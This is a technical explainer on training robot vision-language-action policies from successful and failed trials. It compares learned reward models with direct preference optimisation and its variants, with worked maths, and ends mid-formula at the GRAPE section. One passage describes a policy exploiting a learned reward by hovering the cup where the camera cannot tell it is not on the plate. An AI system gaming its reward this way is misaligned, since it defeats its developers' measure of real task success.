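# Implicit reward modelling from successful and failed robot trials, compared with explicit learned reward models

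## Robot policies, trials and two ways to model reward

A robot policy is a program that turns readings from a robot's cameras and other sensors into motor commands. Many recent policies are neural networks that also accept a written instruction, known as vision-language-action (VLA) policies. Developers train them mostly by imitation. People steer a robot through a task, and the network learns to reproduce the movements in the successful recordings. Failed attempts usually go unused, but two families of methods try to learn from them. One trains a separate model to score attempts, then adjusts the policy until its attempts score highly. The other adjusts the policy directly, without a scorer, to make successful attempts more probable relative to failed ones.

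### What a VLA policy takes in and puts out

At each step, a VLA policy receives images from one or more cameras, the instruction, and usually a reading of the robot's joints and gripper. It returns a command for the arm or, in most recent designs, a "chunk" of several future commands. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, give this as the standard formulation for robots that handle objects. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web, and continue training it on robot data until it outputs actions.

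OpenVLA, an open policy with seven billion parameters, represents movements using a language model's vocabulary. It splits the usual range of each component of a command into 256 equal bins, and each bin replaces one of the 256 least-used vocabulary entries (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*). The network therefore assigns a probability to every movement it could make, just as a language model assigns one to every possible next word.

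The π0 family of policies instead generates continuous movements by flow matching, which starts from random noise and refines it into a smooth chunk of actions. Developers still widely use one of these policies, π0.5, as a base for fine-tuning more than a year after its release, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a report on a household-robot competition. But flow matching gives no easy way to compute how probable a given movement was, as Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in *π\*0.6*. Any method that relies on the policy's action probabilities therefore needs a workaround.

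The example throughout is a robot arm at a table with the instruction "put the cup on the plate". A trial (or trajectory) is one attempt at this task, recorded as a sequence of observations and actions. In the successful trial, the arm reaches for the cup, grips it, lifts it, carries it to the plate and sets it down. The failed trial starts with everything in the same positions, but the gripper closes too near the rim and the arm drops the cup halfway to the plate. The arm then continues to the plate and opens its empty gripper.

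### Copying successful demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the default way to adapt a VLA policy to a robot and a task. It is a form of behavioural cloning, which Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, define in its simplest version. Training cuts the demonstrations up into pairs, each an observation and the action that the demonstrator took there, and then makes those actions as probable as it can:

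$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{(o_t,\,a_t)\in\mathcal{D}}\log \pi(a_t\mid o_t,q)$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ the demonstrated action, $q$ the instruction and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of demonstrations.

This sum doesn't account for where the cup ends up, so the demonstrations have to be successes. Adding the failed trial to $\mathcal{D}$ would make the bad grip more probable, because SFT has no way to mark an action as one to avoid.

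The best-known weakness of imitation is compounding error. Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, as measured on the situations that the demonstrator met. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes can be as high as $T^2\epsilon$, compared with about $T\epsilon$ if the error rate stayed the same throughout. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give this bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, taking it from earlier work by two of them. After a first mistake, the robot may be in a situation that no demonstration contains, where training has put no limit on the error rate, so every remaining step may go wrong. For example, if the gripper closes a centimetre too high, the cup may tilt between the fingers, and if no demonstration shows a tilted cup, the next action is little better than a guess.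 In a cup trial of 100 steps with an error rate of one in a thousand, compounding can raise the expected number of mistakes from 0.1 to as many as 10.

That bound assumes errors that can be counted, as with discrete choices. Robot movements are continuous, which makes the worst case worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that for some control problems the error of a simple policy (smooth, and either deterministic or with a fixed amount of noise) grows exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even when the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. The result covers every method that learns from expert trials alone, whatever its loss function. More complex policies can avoid this worst case, as can demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of situations. Predicting actions in chunks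 is one way to avoid it, and nearly every large robot policy now does this. Lazzati and colleagues also find that chunking reduces compounding error in practice, though they credit part of its benefit to other causes. Failed trials that the robot records itself are not expert data, so the theorem does not establish whether they help.

Even before any drift within a trial, the scene may differ from the demonstrations in the first frame. LIBERO is the simulated benchmark that VLA papers report most often, and many policies now score above 90% on it. Kadam and Parsa describe two sets of tests in which other researchers changed its scenes. In the first, moving the objects slightly from their training positions cut the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 from above 90% to 0%, while π0.5 kept 38% on one group of tasks. In the second, a new camera angle or a new starting pose for the arm cut success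 from about 95% to under 30%, and many policies largely ignored the instruction. These results suggest that the policies had memorised a path through one particular scene rather than learned the task.

DAgger, proposed by Ross and colleagues, is an old remedy for drift. The policy runs, an expert supplies the correct action for each situation it reaches, and the policy is retrained on the enlarged dataset. This addresses the cause of drift, but the expert has to stay available throughout. Amin and colleagues note another limit of imitation, which is that the policy can at best perform as well as the data it copies.

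Failed trials usually go unused. A policy that succeeds half the time produces as many failed trials as successful ones, with no extra work. But *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) reports that builders of imitation datasets deliberately filter out failed trials, and that people who have recordings of failures seldom release them. Some recent policies, including π\*0.6 and π0.7, do train on failed episodes, using an added label for how good each episode or action was. Plain SFT has no way to use such a label.

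### Ranking one trial above another

The simplest label marks which of two trials of the same task is better, and the two labelled trials form a preference pair. Here the trial that ends with the cup on the plate is preferred to the one that ends with the cup on the table. People often find it easier to compare trials than to give each one a number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports this for some of its tasks, in which people compared video clips one to two seconds long. Ideally both trials start from the same state, so that the ranking reflects what the robot did and not an easier position of the cup. A simulation can simply be reset, but on a real table someone has to put everything back by hand.

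To learn from such pairs one needs a rule that connects rankings with scores. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each trial has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a judge preferring trial $A$ to trial $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

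Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so the scores have no natural zero and a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The model is also an approximation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading it as a claim that human values are single numbers. A person might prefer one trial for its gentle grip and another for its speed, but the model combines both qualities into one score.

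### Scoring the trials, or skipping the score

The first way is to train an explicit reward model, a separate network that takes a trial as input, typically as video together with the instruction, and returns a score for the whole trial or for each step. One common training method uses preference pairs and adjusts the network until the better trial in each pair gets the higher score, with the Bradley–Terry formula as the measure of fit. Some reward models for robots learn from estimates of task progress instead of rankings. For the cup task, the trained network should ideally give high scores to videos in which the cup ends up standing on the plate.

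A reward written by hand can give high scores to failed trials. If the reward depends only on how close the cup is to the plate, a cup pushed against the plate's edge scores nearly as well as one standing on it, and a cup lying on its side in the middle of the plate may score perfectly. Christiano and colleagues gave this problem as a reason to learn the reward from people's comparisons.

Reinforcement learning can use a reward model to train the policy. The policy runs, the reward model scores the resulting trials, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to high scores more probable. The reward model can also help choose actions without further training. The policy proposes several actions, and the robot carries out the one whose predicted outcome scores highest.

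There is an obvious danger here. The reward model learned from a limited set of trials and is reliable only near them. A policy that chases its score without restraint may wander off to behaviour that the reward model rates highly by mistake, such as holding the cup just above the plate at an angle where the camera cannot tell the difference. So the usual objective subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\zeta\sim\pi}\big[r(\zeta)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\zeta)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\zeta)\big]$$

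$\zeta$ is a trial and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training, normally the product of SFT. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from that copy. It is zero when the two assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the new policy favours trials that the old one would rarely have produced. $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Lowering it lets the policy move further from what SFT taught it to follow the reward, including the reward's errors. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that in language models the penalty also stops the model from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

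Their paper also introduced the second route, direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO starts from the same penalised objective and the same Bradley–Terry model, but trains no separate scorer. It trains the policy directly on the preference pair, making the better trial more probable relative to the worse one, with both probabilities measured against the reference policy. The policy's own probabilities thus serve as the score, an implicit reward. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to VLA policies by comparing whole robot trials.

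On the cup task, both methods learn from the same two recordings. The reward model scores the camera images, and the policy changes only later, when those scores guide its training. DPO directly changes the probabilities of the recorded movements, making the firm grip more probable relative to the grip near the rim. With DPO, no separate part of the system assesses whether a cup is on a plate.

### Recorded trials and fresh ones

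A second distinction, between offline and online training, is separate from the first, though the two are easy to confuse. Offline training uses a fixed set of trials recorded beforehand. In online training, the policy produces new trials as it learns, so the feedback is about its current behaviour. This matters because a changing policy soon reaches situations missing from the old recordings, which is another case of the compounding-error problem. New trials also expose mistakes in a reward model before the policy can exploit them for long, which is partly why Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons during training. However, online training takes more robot time, and somebody has to pick up the cup after each new trial of the cup task.

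DPO is usually offline, while PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, are online, but neither pairing is required. Zhang and colleagues apply their form of DPO to a new batch of trials from the current policy in every round. Amin and colleagues train a separate model to judge progress, then alternate between collecting trials on the robot and training offline on all the data gathered so far. An experiment that compares online PPO with offline DPO therefore changes both the form of the reward and the freshness of the data, so if PPO performs better, the explicit reward may not be the cause.

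### New cups, new positions, new wording

The question is which route works better in conditions outside the training data, or "out of distribution". Liu and colleagues sort these conditions for a VLA policy into changes of vision, semantics and execution. A change of vision might be a different table surface. A change of semantics might be a mug of an unfamiliar shape in place of the cup, or an instruction reworded as "set the mug down on the dish". A change of execution might be a different starting position for the plate, or someone moving the cup while the arm is reaching for it. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a single figure for "generalisation" can mislead.

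When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they left the general form of this question open for language models. In robotics, an explicit reward model may score a trial with the unfamiliar mug too highly, and reinforcement learning will then strengthen whatever behaviour earned that score. DPO avoids this failure because it has no separate reward model. But it trains on recorded movements with the old cup, and what it learns transfers to the new mug only as far as the network treats the two alike. A ranking of whole trials also does not show which step went wrong. In the failed trial, the arm reached for the cup correctly but then gripped it too near the rim. DPO makes the reach less likely along with the grip, except where a similar reach in the successful trial offsets this.

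## How a policy's own probabilities can stand for a reward

DPO needs no separate scorer because the formula for the best policy under the previous section's penalised objective can be solved for the reward. Given a policy, the rearranged formula gives the reward which that policy is best for. This algebra holds exactly for a language model writing a single answer, but a robot arm meets only some of its conditions.

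### From a reward to a policy and back

Fix one instruction $q$ and one starting state $s_1$, meaning the positions of the cup, the plate and the arm. With the divergence written out, the objective is to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\sim\pi}\left[r(\zeta)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\zeta)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\zeta)}\right]$$

Suppose for now that a policy can assign any probabilities at all to whole trials, as long as they add up to one. Consider this one:

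$$\pi^*(\zeta)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\zeta)\,e^{r(\zeta)/\beta},\qquad Z(q,s_1)=\sum_{\zeta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\zeta)\,e^{r(\zeta)/\beta}$$

It multiplies the reference policy's probability for each trial by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The normalising term $Z$ only rescales the results so that they add up to one. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big]$$

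$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a divergence is never below zero, so the objective is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose only two trials are possible: a good one with reward 1, and one where the robot drops the cup, with reward 0. The reference policy produces each half the time. With $\beta=1$, the two factors are 2.72 and 1, $Z$ is 1.86, and the best policy succeeds 73% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it would succeed more than 99.99% of the time.

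Now take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(\zeta)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(\zeta)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\zeta)}+\beta\log Z(q,s_1)$$

In the two-trial case, the log-ratios are 0.38 for the success and −0.62 for the failure. Adding $\log Z$, which is 0.62, to each gives back the rewards of 1 and 0. For a real task nobody can compute $Z$, since it sums over every trial the robot could carry out. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z$ is the same in both, so it cancels, leaving only probabilities that can be computed from the two policies. Rafailov and colleagues, in the original DPO paper, then replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the network in training, $\pi_\theta$, and adjust that network until it predicts the recorded preferences as well as possible.

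For a robot, the probability of a trial is a product of two sorts of factor: the probability of each action given the observation before it, and the probability of each new observation given what the arm has just done. The second sort does not depend on the policy, so it drops out of the ratio. That leaves a sum over time steps. For a better trial $w$ and a worse trial $l$, the margin $m$ and the loss are

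$$m=\beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w\mid o_t^w,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^w\mid o_t^w,q)}-\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid o_t^l,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^l\mid o_t^l,q)}\right],\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Multiplying each of the two sums by $\beta$ gives the implicit reward of its trial. Zhang and colleagues call training on this loss trajectory-wise preference optimization (TPO). GRAPE ranks trials with a composite score and then applies TPO to them. As written, the loss assumes the current observation is enough to choose an action, but Zhang and colleagues say it adapts easily to policies that also use earlier observations.

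A training step makes every action of the better trial more probable and every action of the worse trial less probable. The size of the step depends on how well the policy already orders the pair. It is half its maximum when training begins and the margin is zero, approaches the maximum when the policy orders the pair very wrongly, and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that their language models could degenerate without this weighting.

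The implicit form is also provably as expressive as an explicit reward. Under mild assumptions, any reward function has a matching policy whose implicit reward differs from it only by a term that depends on the starting point, which changes neither the rankings nor the best policy. With unlimited data and perfect training, the implicit and explicit methods would therefore produce the same policy. If one generalises better in practice, the reason must lie in the limited data, the networks and their training, or a condition the proof assumes.

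One such condition is that both trials share the instruction and the starting state. Zhang and colleagues write the normalising term as $Z(\zeta)$, as though it could vary between trials, in which case it would not cancel. Their pairs start from the same initial state, so the loss is unaffected. Suppose instead that the success began with the cup beside the plate, where the reference policy succeeds 90% of the time, and the failure began with the cup at the far edge of the table, where it succeeds 20% of the time. With rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta=1$, $\log Z$ is 0.93 for the easy start and 0.30 for the hard one. The rewards differ by 1, but about 0.64 of that comes from the starting positions and 0.36 from what the policy did. The loss has no term for the 0.64, so training wrongly attributes it to the arm's movements.

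The same problem rules out learning from single scored trials in this way. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) points out that without a second trial from the same starting point, the normalising term does not cancel, and training has to learn it explicitly.

### The loss fixes only a difference

Take two trials of three steps each and set $\beta=0.1$. Before training, the policy and its reference agree, every ratio is 1, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose that after some training the policy gives each action of the successful trial 1.2 times its reference probability, and each action of the failed trial 0.9 times. The margin is then

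$$m=0.1\times\big(3\log 1.2-3\log 0.9\big)=0.1\times(0.547+0.316)=0.086$$

and the loss has fallen to 0.651. This is what one would hope for. But now suppose that the ratios had come out as 0.6 and 0.45 instead.

| | Ratios 1.2 and 0.9 | Ratios 0.6 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the successful trial, relative to the reference | 1.728 | 0.216 |
| Probability of the failed trial, relative to the reference | 0.729 | 0.091 |
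| Implicit reward of the success | +0.055 | −0.153 |
| Implicit reward of the failure | −0.032 | −0.240 |
| Margin | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Loss | 0.651 | 0.651 |

The loss is the same as in the first case, but the policy is now only about a fifth as likely to repeat the successful trial as it was before training. Both trials are an eighth as likely as in the first case, and subtracting the logarithms cancels this common factor. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) states that multiplying both probabilities by any common number leaves the DPO loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine the policy without further constraints.

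Any probability that a trial loses must go to other trials. If the reference policy produced each of these two trials 20% of the time, the first outcome leaves 51% for all other trials and the second leaves 94%. Nobody has recorded or ranked those other trials, which may include better ways of placing the cup or an arm waving about above the table.

The penalty in the original objective should prevent this, since it covers every trial the policy might produce. The DPO loss contains that penalty only through the log-ratios of the recorded trials. If the comparisons linked every possible trial to every other, the margins, together with the rule that probabilities add up to one, would determine the policy. Robot data covers far too few trials for this. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, show for a closely related loss that many policies fit a finite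 set of comparisons equally well, because there are far more combinations of state and action than comparisons. Some of those policies put most of their probability on actions that never appear in the data.

Some decline in the probability of good trials is expected. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, note that the implicit reward, averaged over what the reference policy would do, equals minus $\beta$ times a divergence between the reference and the trained policy. This average starts at zero and must become negative as soon as the policy changes. Developers often build the reference by fine-tuning on the preferred examples, so the probability of those examples then falls on average. In the paper's experiment with a summarising language model fine-tuned on preferred answers, the implicit rewards of good and bad answers both fell during later preference training, while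 the margin between them grew. Without the fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of good answers stayed above zero. A simulated robot picking objects from a bin showed the same contrast under a related loss.

For robots, the argument applies in full if the better trials are the demonstrations that the reference policy already copies. But if they are the best few of the reference policy's own varied attempts, they are not average samples, and the argument does not rule out their probability rising while that of mediocre attempts falls.

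*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined where the missing probability goes, using a toy problem small enough to compute the probability of every path during training with DPO and two similar losses. Under DPO, the preferred path seemed able to keep a good share of the probability, but the curves were too noisy to be reliable. On real robots, the drop in probability can be severe enough to ruin a policy, and the fixes are best discussed with those experiments.

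Preference training may also make a policy worse at tasks it already does well. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that the DPO loss can nearly always fall further as the policy moves away from its reference, even where the reference was already ideal. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a policy that minimises such a loss and improves on the inputs where the reference was poor must get worse on some inputs where the reference was optimal. The theorem assumes an ideal policy that gives every possible response some probability. This assumption suits writing, where tastes differ, better than robot tasks that clearly succeed or fail, such as standing a cup on a plate. The result is still a reason to retest old tasks after preference training on new ones.

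### When the outcome is partly luck

The derivation assumed that a policy can assign any probabilities to whole trials. This is true for a language model, because the text so far and the next word determine the next state. But a robot's policy controls only the robot's actions, not how the environment responds to them.

If a cup is so slippery that the only available grip holds it half the time, no policy can succeed 73% of the time, even though the formula gives that figure here just as it did in the two-trial case. The arm makes the same movement in the success and in the failure, so both log-ratios and the margin are zero, and the loss stays at 0.693 however long training continues.

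A step-by-step version of the derivation shows where luck comes in. It uses the value function $V(s)$, the return that the best policy can expect from state $s$ after paying the penalty. For text, Rafailov and colleagues, in *From r to Q*, obtain

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

If we add this up over a trial, the value of each state in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. Only $V(s_1)$ remains, and it cancels between two trials with the same start. The normalising terms therefore cancel even in a task of several steps, provided that each action has only one possible result. This answers the objection in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) that they cannot cancel in such a task because every state has its own.

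If an action can have several results, the best policy depends on the average of $V(s_{t+1})$ over all of them, while the recorded trial contains just one. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, work out what is left over:

$$r(\zeta)=\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V(s_1)+\sum_{t}\Big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big]\Big)$$

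The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better or worse each new state turned out than expected given the action. For the slippery cup, the log-ratio is 0 and the starting value is 0.5. The last sum is 0.5 in the lucky trial, for a total reward of 1, and -0.5 in the unlucky one, for a total of 0. Luck accounts for the entire difference in reward, but the loss has no term for it.

Xiong and colleagues can ignore the last sum because their agents solve mathematics problems by running code, and the same code always returns the same output. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) relies on the same property for software tasks, as does the extension of DPO to sequential decisions in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024). Xiong and colleagues say that when the environment's responses are random, the loss is biased and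 does not lead to the best policy. The likely size of the error grows with the variance of the random outcomes along the way. They suggest training a second network to estimate $V$ and using it to correct the margin, but concede that this makes direct preference learning hard to distinguish from ordinary reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues go further and say that no loss of the DPO type can be exact in general in changing environments of this kind.

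How much this matters for a robot depends on the task. Contact is the obvious source of chance, because a cup can slip if a fingertip lands a millimetre to one side. Anything the camera cannot show, such as whether the cup is full or its handle is greasy, is also a matter of chance relative to what the policy observes.

With plain success-or-failure labels, luck mostly weakens the training signal. Suppose a firm grip holds 80% of the time and a loose one 50%. If we pair trials of the two grips and keep only the pairs in which exactly one succeeded, the firm grip wins four out of five. The fifth pushes the policy the wrong way, but with enough pairs the correct preference outweighs it. Graded scores are riskier because comparing single trials can favor the worse grip. A grip that always scores 0.5 is better on average than one that scores 0.6 in 60% of trials and 0 in the rest, yet it loses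 60% of the comparisons. Reinforcement learning averages scores over many trials, so it would favor the steady grip, as long as the reward model had learned the sizes of the scores and not just their order.

The implicit reward also never includes the image after the last action, which shows where the cup ended up, because each of its terms scores an action given the observation before it. During training, the preference label supplies the missing information about the outcome. After training, the implicit reward scores a new trial's actions without using that final image. An explicit reward model can score the final image, and it can also score a video without recorded actions, including one of a person or a different robot.

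### Reading a preference as a statement about regret

So far, a preference has meant that one trial earned more reward than another. Hejna and colleagues argue that people often mean something else. Suppose the robot is rewarded only when the cup reaches the plate. In one short clip the arm carries the cup towards the plate, and in another it carries the cup away. The cup doesn't reach the plate in either clip, so both earn nothing. A judge who compared only their rewards would be indifferent, but people would prefer the first clip.

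Their method, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), reads the preference as a statement about regret, or how far the actions fell short of the best ones available. Regret is the advantage with its sign reversed, where the advantage $A^*(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the return expected from state $s$ under the best policy. The chance of preferring segment $w$ to segment $l$ becomes

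$$P(w\succ l)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\sum_t\gamma^t A^*(s_t^w,a_t^w)\,-\,\sum_t\gamma^t A^*(s_t^l,a_t^l)\right)}}$$

with a discount $\gamma$ that lets later steps count for less. In the form that penalises divergence from a reference policy, which Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, use for simulated continuous control, the advantage is simply

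$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

Substituting the second formula into the first, with $\gamma$ set to 1 and $\alpha$ renamed $\beta$, gives the TPO margin. The two methods use the same arithmetic but differ in what a label has to mean for that arithmetic to be correct.

If labels do reflect regret, two of the difficulties above go away. An advantage is measured relative to the state in which the robot took the action, so a convenient starting position no longer inflates the score, and the two segments can begin in different places. An advantage also averages over everything that might happen next, so a good grip still scores well if the cup then slips. Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, CPL recovers the best policy in any environment, including those with random outcomes. DPO is the special case of CPL in which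 segments are one step long and start in the same state.

CPL's guarantee assumes a judge who ranks trials by regret. *SP3O* (2026) objects that such a judge must know what each action was likely to lead to, and hence how the whole environment behaves. Its own preference model requires less knowledge and falls between the reward and regret readings of preferences. An automatic check that the cup is on the plate does not rank by regret, because it marks a lucky grip as better than an identical unlucky one, although their regret is the same. A similar loss is therefore not enough to extend CPL's guarantee to a robot method that labels trials by success.

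The margin problem also remains. CPL's guarantee holds only with unlimited data, so for finite data Hejna and colleagues multiply the worse segment's sum by a number $\lambda$ below 1. In the worked example, $\lambda=0.5$ gives a loss of about 0.66 for the ratios 1.2 and 0.9, and about 0.71 for 0.6 and 0.45. The two losses were equal without the correction, but now the policy that kept the successful trial likely has the lower loss.

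The researchers tested CPL on six simulated manipulation tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. For each task, they recorded 2,500 attempts by policies that succeeded about half the time, cut out 64-step segments, and used an expert policy's value estimates to label the comparisons, so the labels followed regret. The main baseline learned an explicit reward from the same comparisons and then trained a policy on it, also offline. With simulator state as input and one comparison for every two segments, CPL beat the methods trained on the same data on five of the six tasks. With camera images, CPL and this baseline performed about equally. When the researchers compared every segment with every other, CPL led from images on four tasks and tied on a fifth. It also trained in 10.2 hours, against 16.5 for the baseline, with less than a quarter of the parameters. Both methods learned from the same recordings,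 so fresher data cannot explain the difference, an advantage over most comparisons of this kind.

The labels in that test were ideal for CPL, though. Results were mixed in a second test with less ideal labels, taken from people's preferences for simulated walking and hopping bodies. CPL scored 109 against the rival's 89 on one hopping dataset, but 48 against 72 on one of the walking datasets. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking labels did not follow regret, because a single person had produced them by a rule fixed in advance.

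Misinterpreting the labels does less harm with an explicit reward model. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a reward model trained in the ordinary way on regret-based labels approximates the advantage, and that maximising this still leads to an equivalent best policy.

### One label for every step

Ranking whole trials penalizes the good reach in the failed cup trial as well as the bad grip. TPO's gradient gives every action in that trial the same downward weight, about 0.048 in the worked example. Working out which steps caused the failure is the credit-assignment problem.

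*ForkGRPO* (2026) estimates how often training misassigns credit in language models that get one outcome per answer. Roughly 8% to 38% of the segments in failed answers had raised the chance of success, but training made them less likely anyway. Training less often reinforced harmful segments, as only about 1% to 5% of the segments in successful answers had lowered the chance of success. *Temporal GRPO* (2026) calls the same effect in robot policies "trajectory-level credit aliasing". A robot that completes several stages and then fails receives a negative signal for the completed stages too. That paper concerns online reinforcement learning, so the problem comes from having one verdict per trial, not from the implicit reward itself. An explicit reward model that returns only a whole-trial score does no better. One that scores each step might do better if its step scores are accurate.

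Pairing trials helps somewhat. If both trials began with exactly the same images and actions, the terms for those steps would cancel, and training would concentrate on the point where the trials diverge. *R³L* (2026), a training method for language agents, builds such pairs deliberately. It restarts a failed attempt from a chosen turn and leaves the shared beginning out of the update, because that part carries no information about which attempt was better. A simulator could restart a robot mid-trial in the same way. But two reaches by a real robot are never quite identical, so their terms cancel only to the extent that the network treats them as the same movement.

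With many pairs of trials, a policy can also learn about single steps from whole-trial labels. A good reach turns up in successful trials at least as often as in failed ones, so the pushes up and down on its probability should roughly balance, while the bad grip appears mainly in failures and keeps losing probability. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues inserted a false salary and a false job title into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, then computed the implicit reward of each word under a DPO-trained model. The false words stood out and the others hardly changed. This result is encouraging, but it rests on text examples inspected by eye. They also caution that their step-by-step reading does not hold in general for continuous actions. With a few dozen robot trials, there may be too few pairs for the pushes on good steps to balance out.

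In *STARE-VLA*, Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) call TPO's credit assignment ambiguous for these reasons and compare trials stage by stage instead. Their formula for TPO divides the sum of a trial's log-ratios by the number of steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues use the sum itself.

When both trials are equally long, averaging changes only the scale of $\beta$. Averaging over three steps turns the margin of 0.086 into 0.029, and tripling $\beta$ restores it. But trials often differ in length, because a robot that succeeds can stop while one that fails may continue until time runs out. Suppose that the success took 60 steps and the failure 120, and that training has lowered the log-probability of every action in both by 0.01. The policy has learned nothing about which actions are good, but the sums are −0.6 and −1.2, so the margin is positive and the loss goes down. With averages, both trials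 come to −0.01 and the margin is zero. Summing therefore lets training reduce the loss simply by making all recorded actions less likely whenever the failures are longer.

The derivation, however, produces the sum, which is the log-ratio for the whole trial, rather than an average. Shi and colleagues justify normalising by length, but only after changing the penalty. Their penalty applies to how often a policy visits each combination of state and action, which makes the normalising term the same constant everywhere. A longer trial still accumulates more copies of that constant, and dividing by length removes the excess. Their loss is not a plain average either, because it gives early steps more weight. For a trial of three steps with hardly any discounting, the weights are close to 1, 2/3 and 1/3. If the steps are reach, grip and carry, the loss would penalise the faultless reach in the failed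 cup trial more than the grip that dropped the cup.

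## GRAPE: how it learns from trials, and its own experiments

The TPO loss works on pairs of trials in which one trial is already labelled "better". GRAPE is a complete training procedure around that loss, and most of its steps produce those labels. Zhang and colleagues presented it at an ICLR 2025 workshop, with OpenVLA as the policy. GRAPE scores every trial with a reward formula assembled by hand, not a learned reward model, and uses the scores to decide which trial in a pair is better.

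### From a recorded trial to a score

A round starts with the current policy attempting each task several times (five in the experiments) from the same starting state. A vision-language model then divides the task into stages. For the cup, these would be grasping it, moving it to the plate and setting it down. For the real robot, Zhang and colleagues gave a model named Hamster the instruction and a picture of the starting scene, then split the recorded trials at the points it returned. Image-segmentation models locate the keypoints, positions that matter to the task, such as the centres of the cup and the plate.

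Next, the language model GPT-4o writes cost functions for each stage. Each one is a few lines of Python that take the position of the gripper and the keypoints and return a number, where lower is better. Some costs concern the arm's path to its target and others concern collisions. GRAPE combines them into an external score:

$$R_{\mathrm{ext}}(\zeta)=\prod_{i=1}^{S}\exp\Big(-\sum_{j} w_{ij}\max(0,\;C_{ij}-\tau_{ij})\Big)$$

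Here $C_{ij}$ is the $j$-th cost in stage $i$, $w_{ij}$ is its weight, and $\tau_{ij}$ is the tolerance below which the cost is ignored. A trial that stays within every tolerance scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the costs that exceed their tolerances grow.

Zhang and colleagues multiply the stage scores instead of adding them, because a trial that goes wrong early is unlikely to recover. But each stage's score is an exponential of its cost, so the product equals one exponential of the summed costs. An early mistake therefore lowers the external score exactly as much as a late mistake of the same size, and ranking trials by this score alone gives the same order as ranking them by total cost.

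The full score adds two more terms:

$$R(\zeta)=\lambda_1\log\pi(\zeta)+\lambda_2R_{\mathrm{ext}}(\zeta)+\lambda_3 I(\zeta)$$

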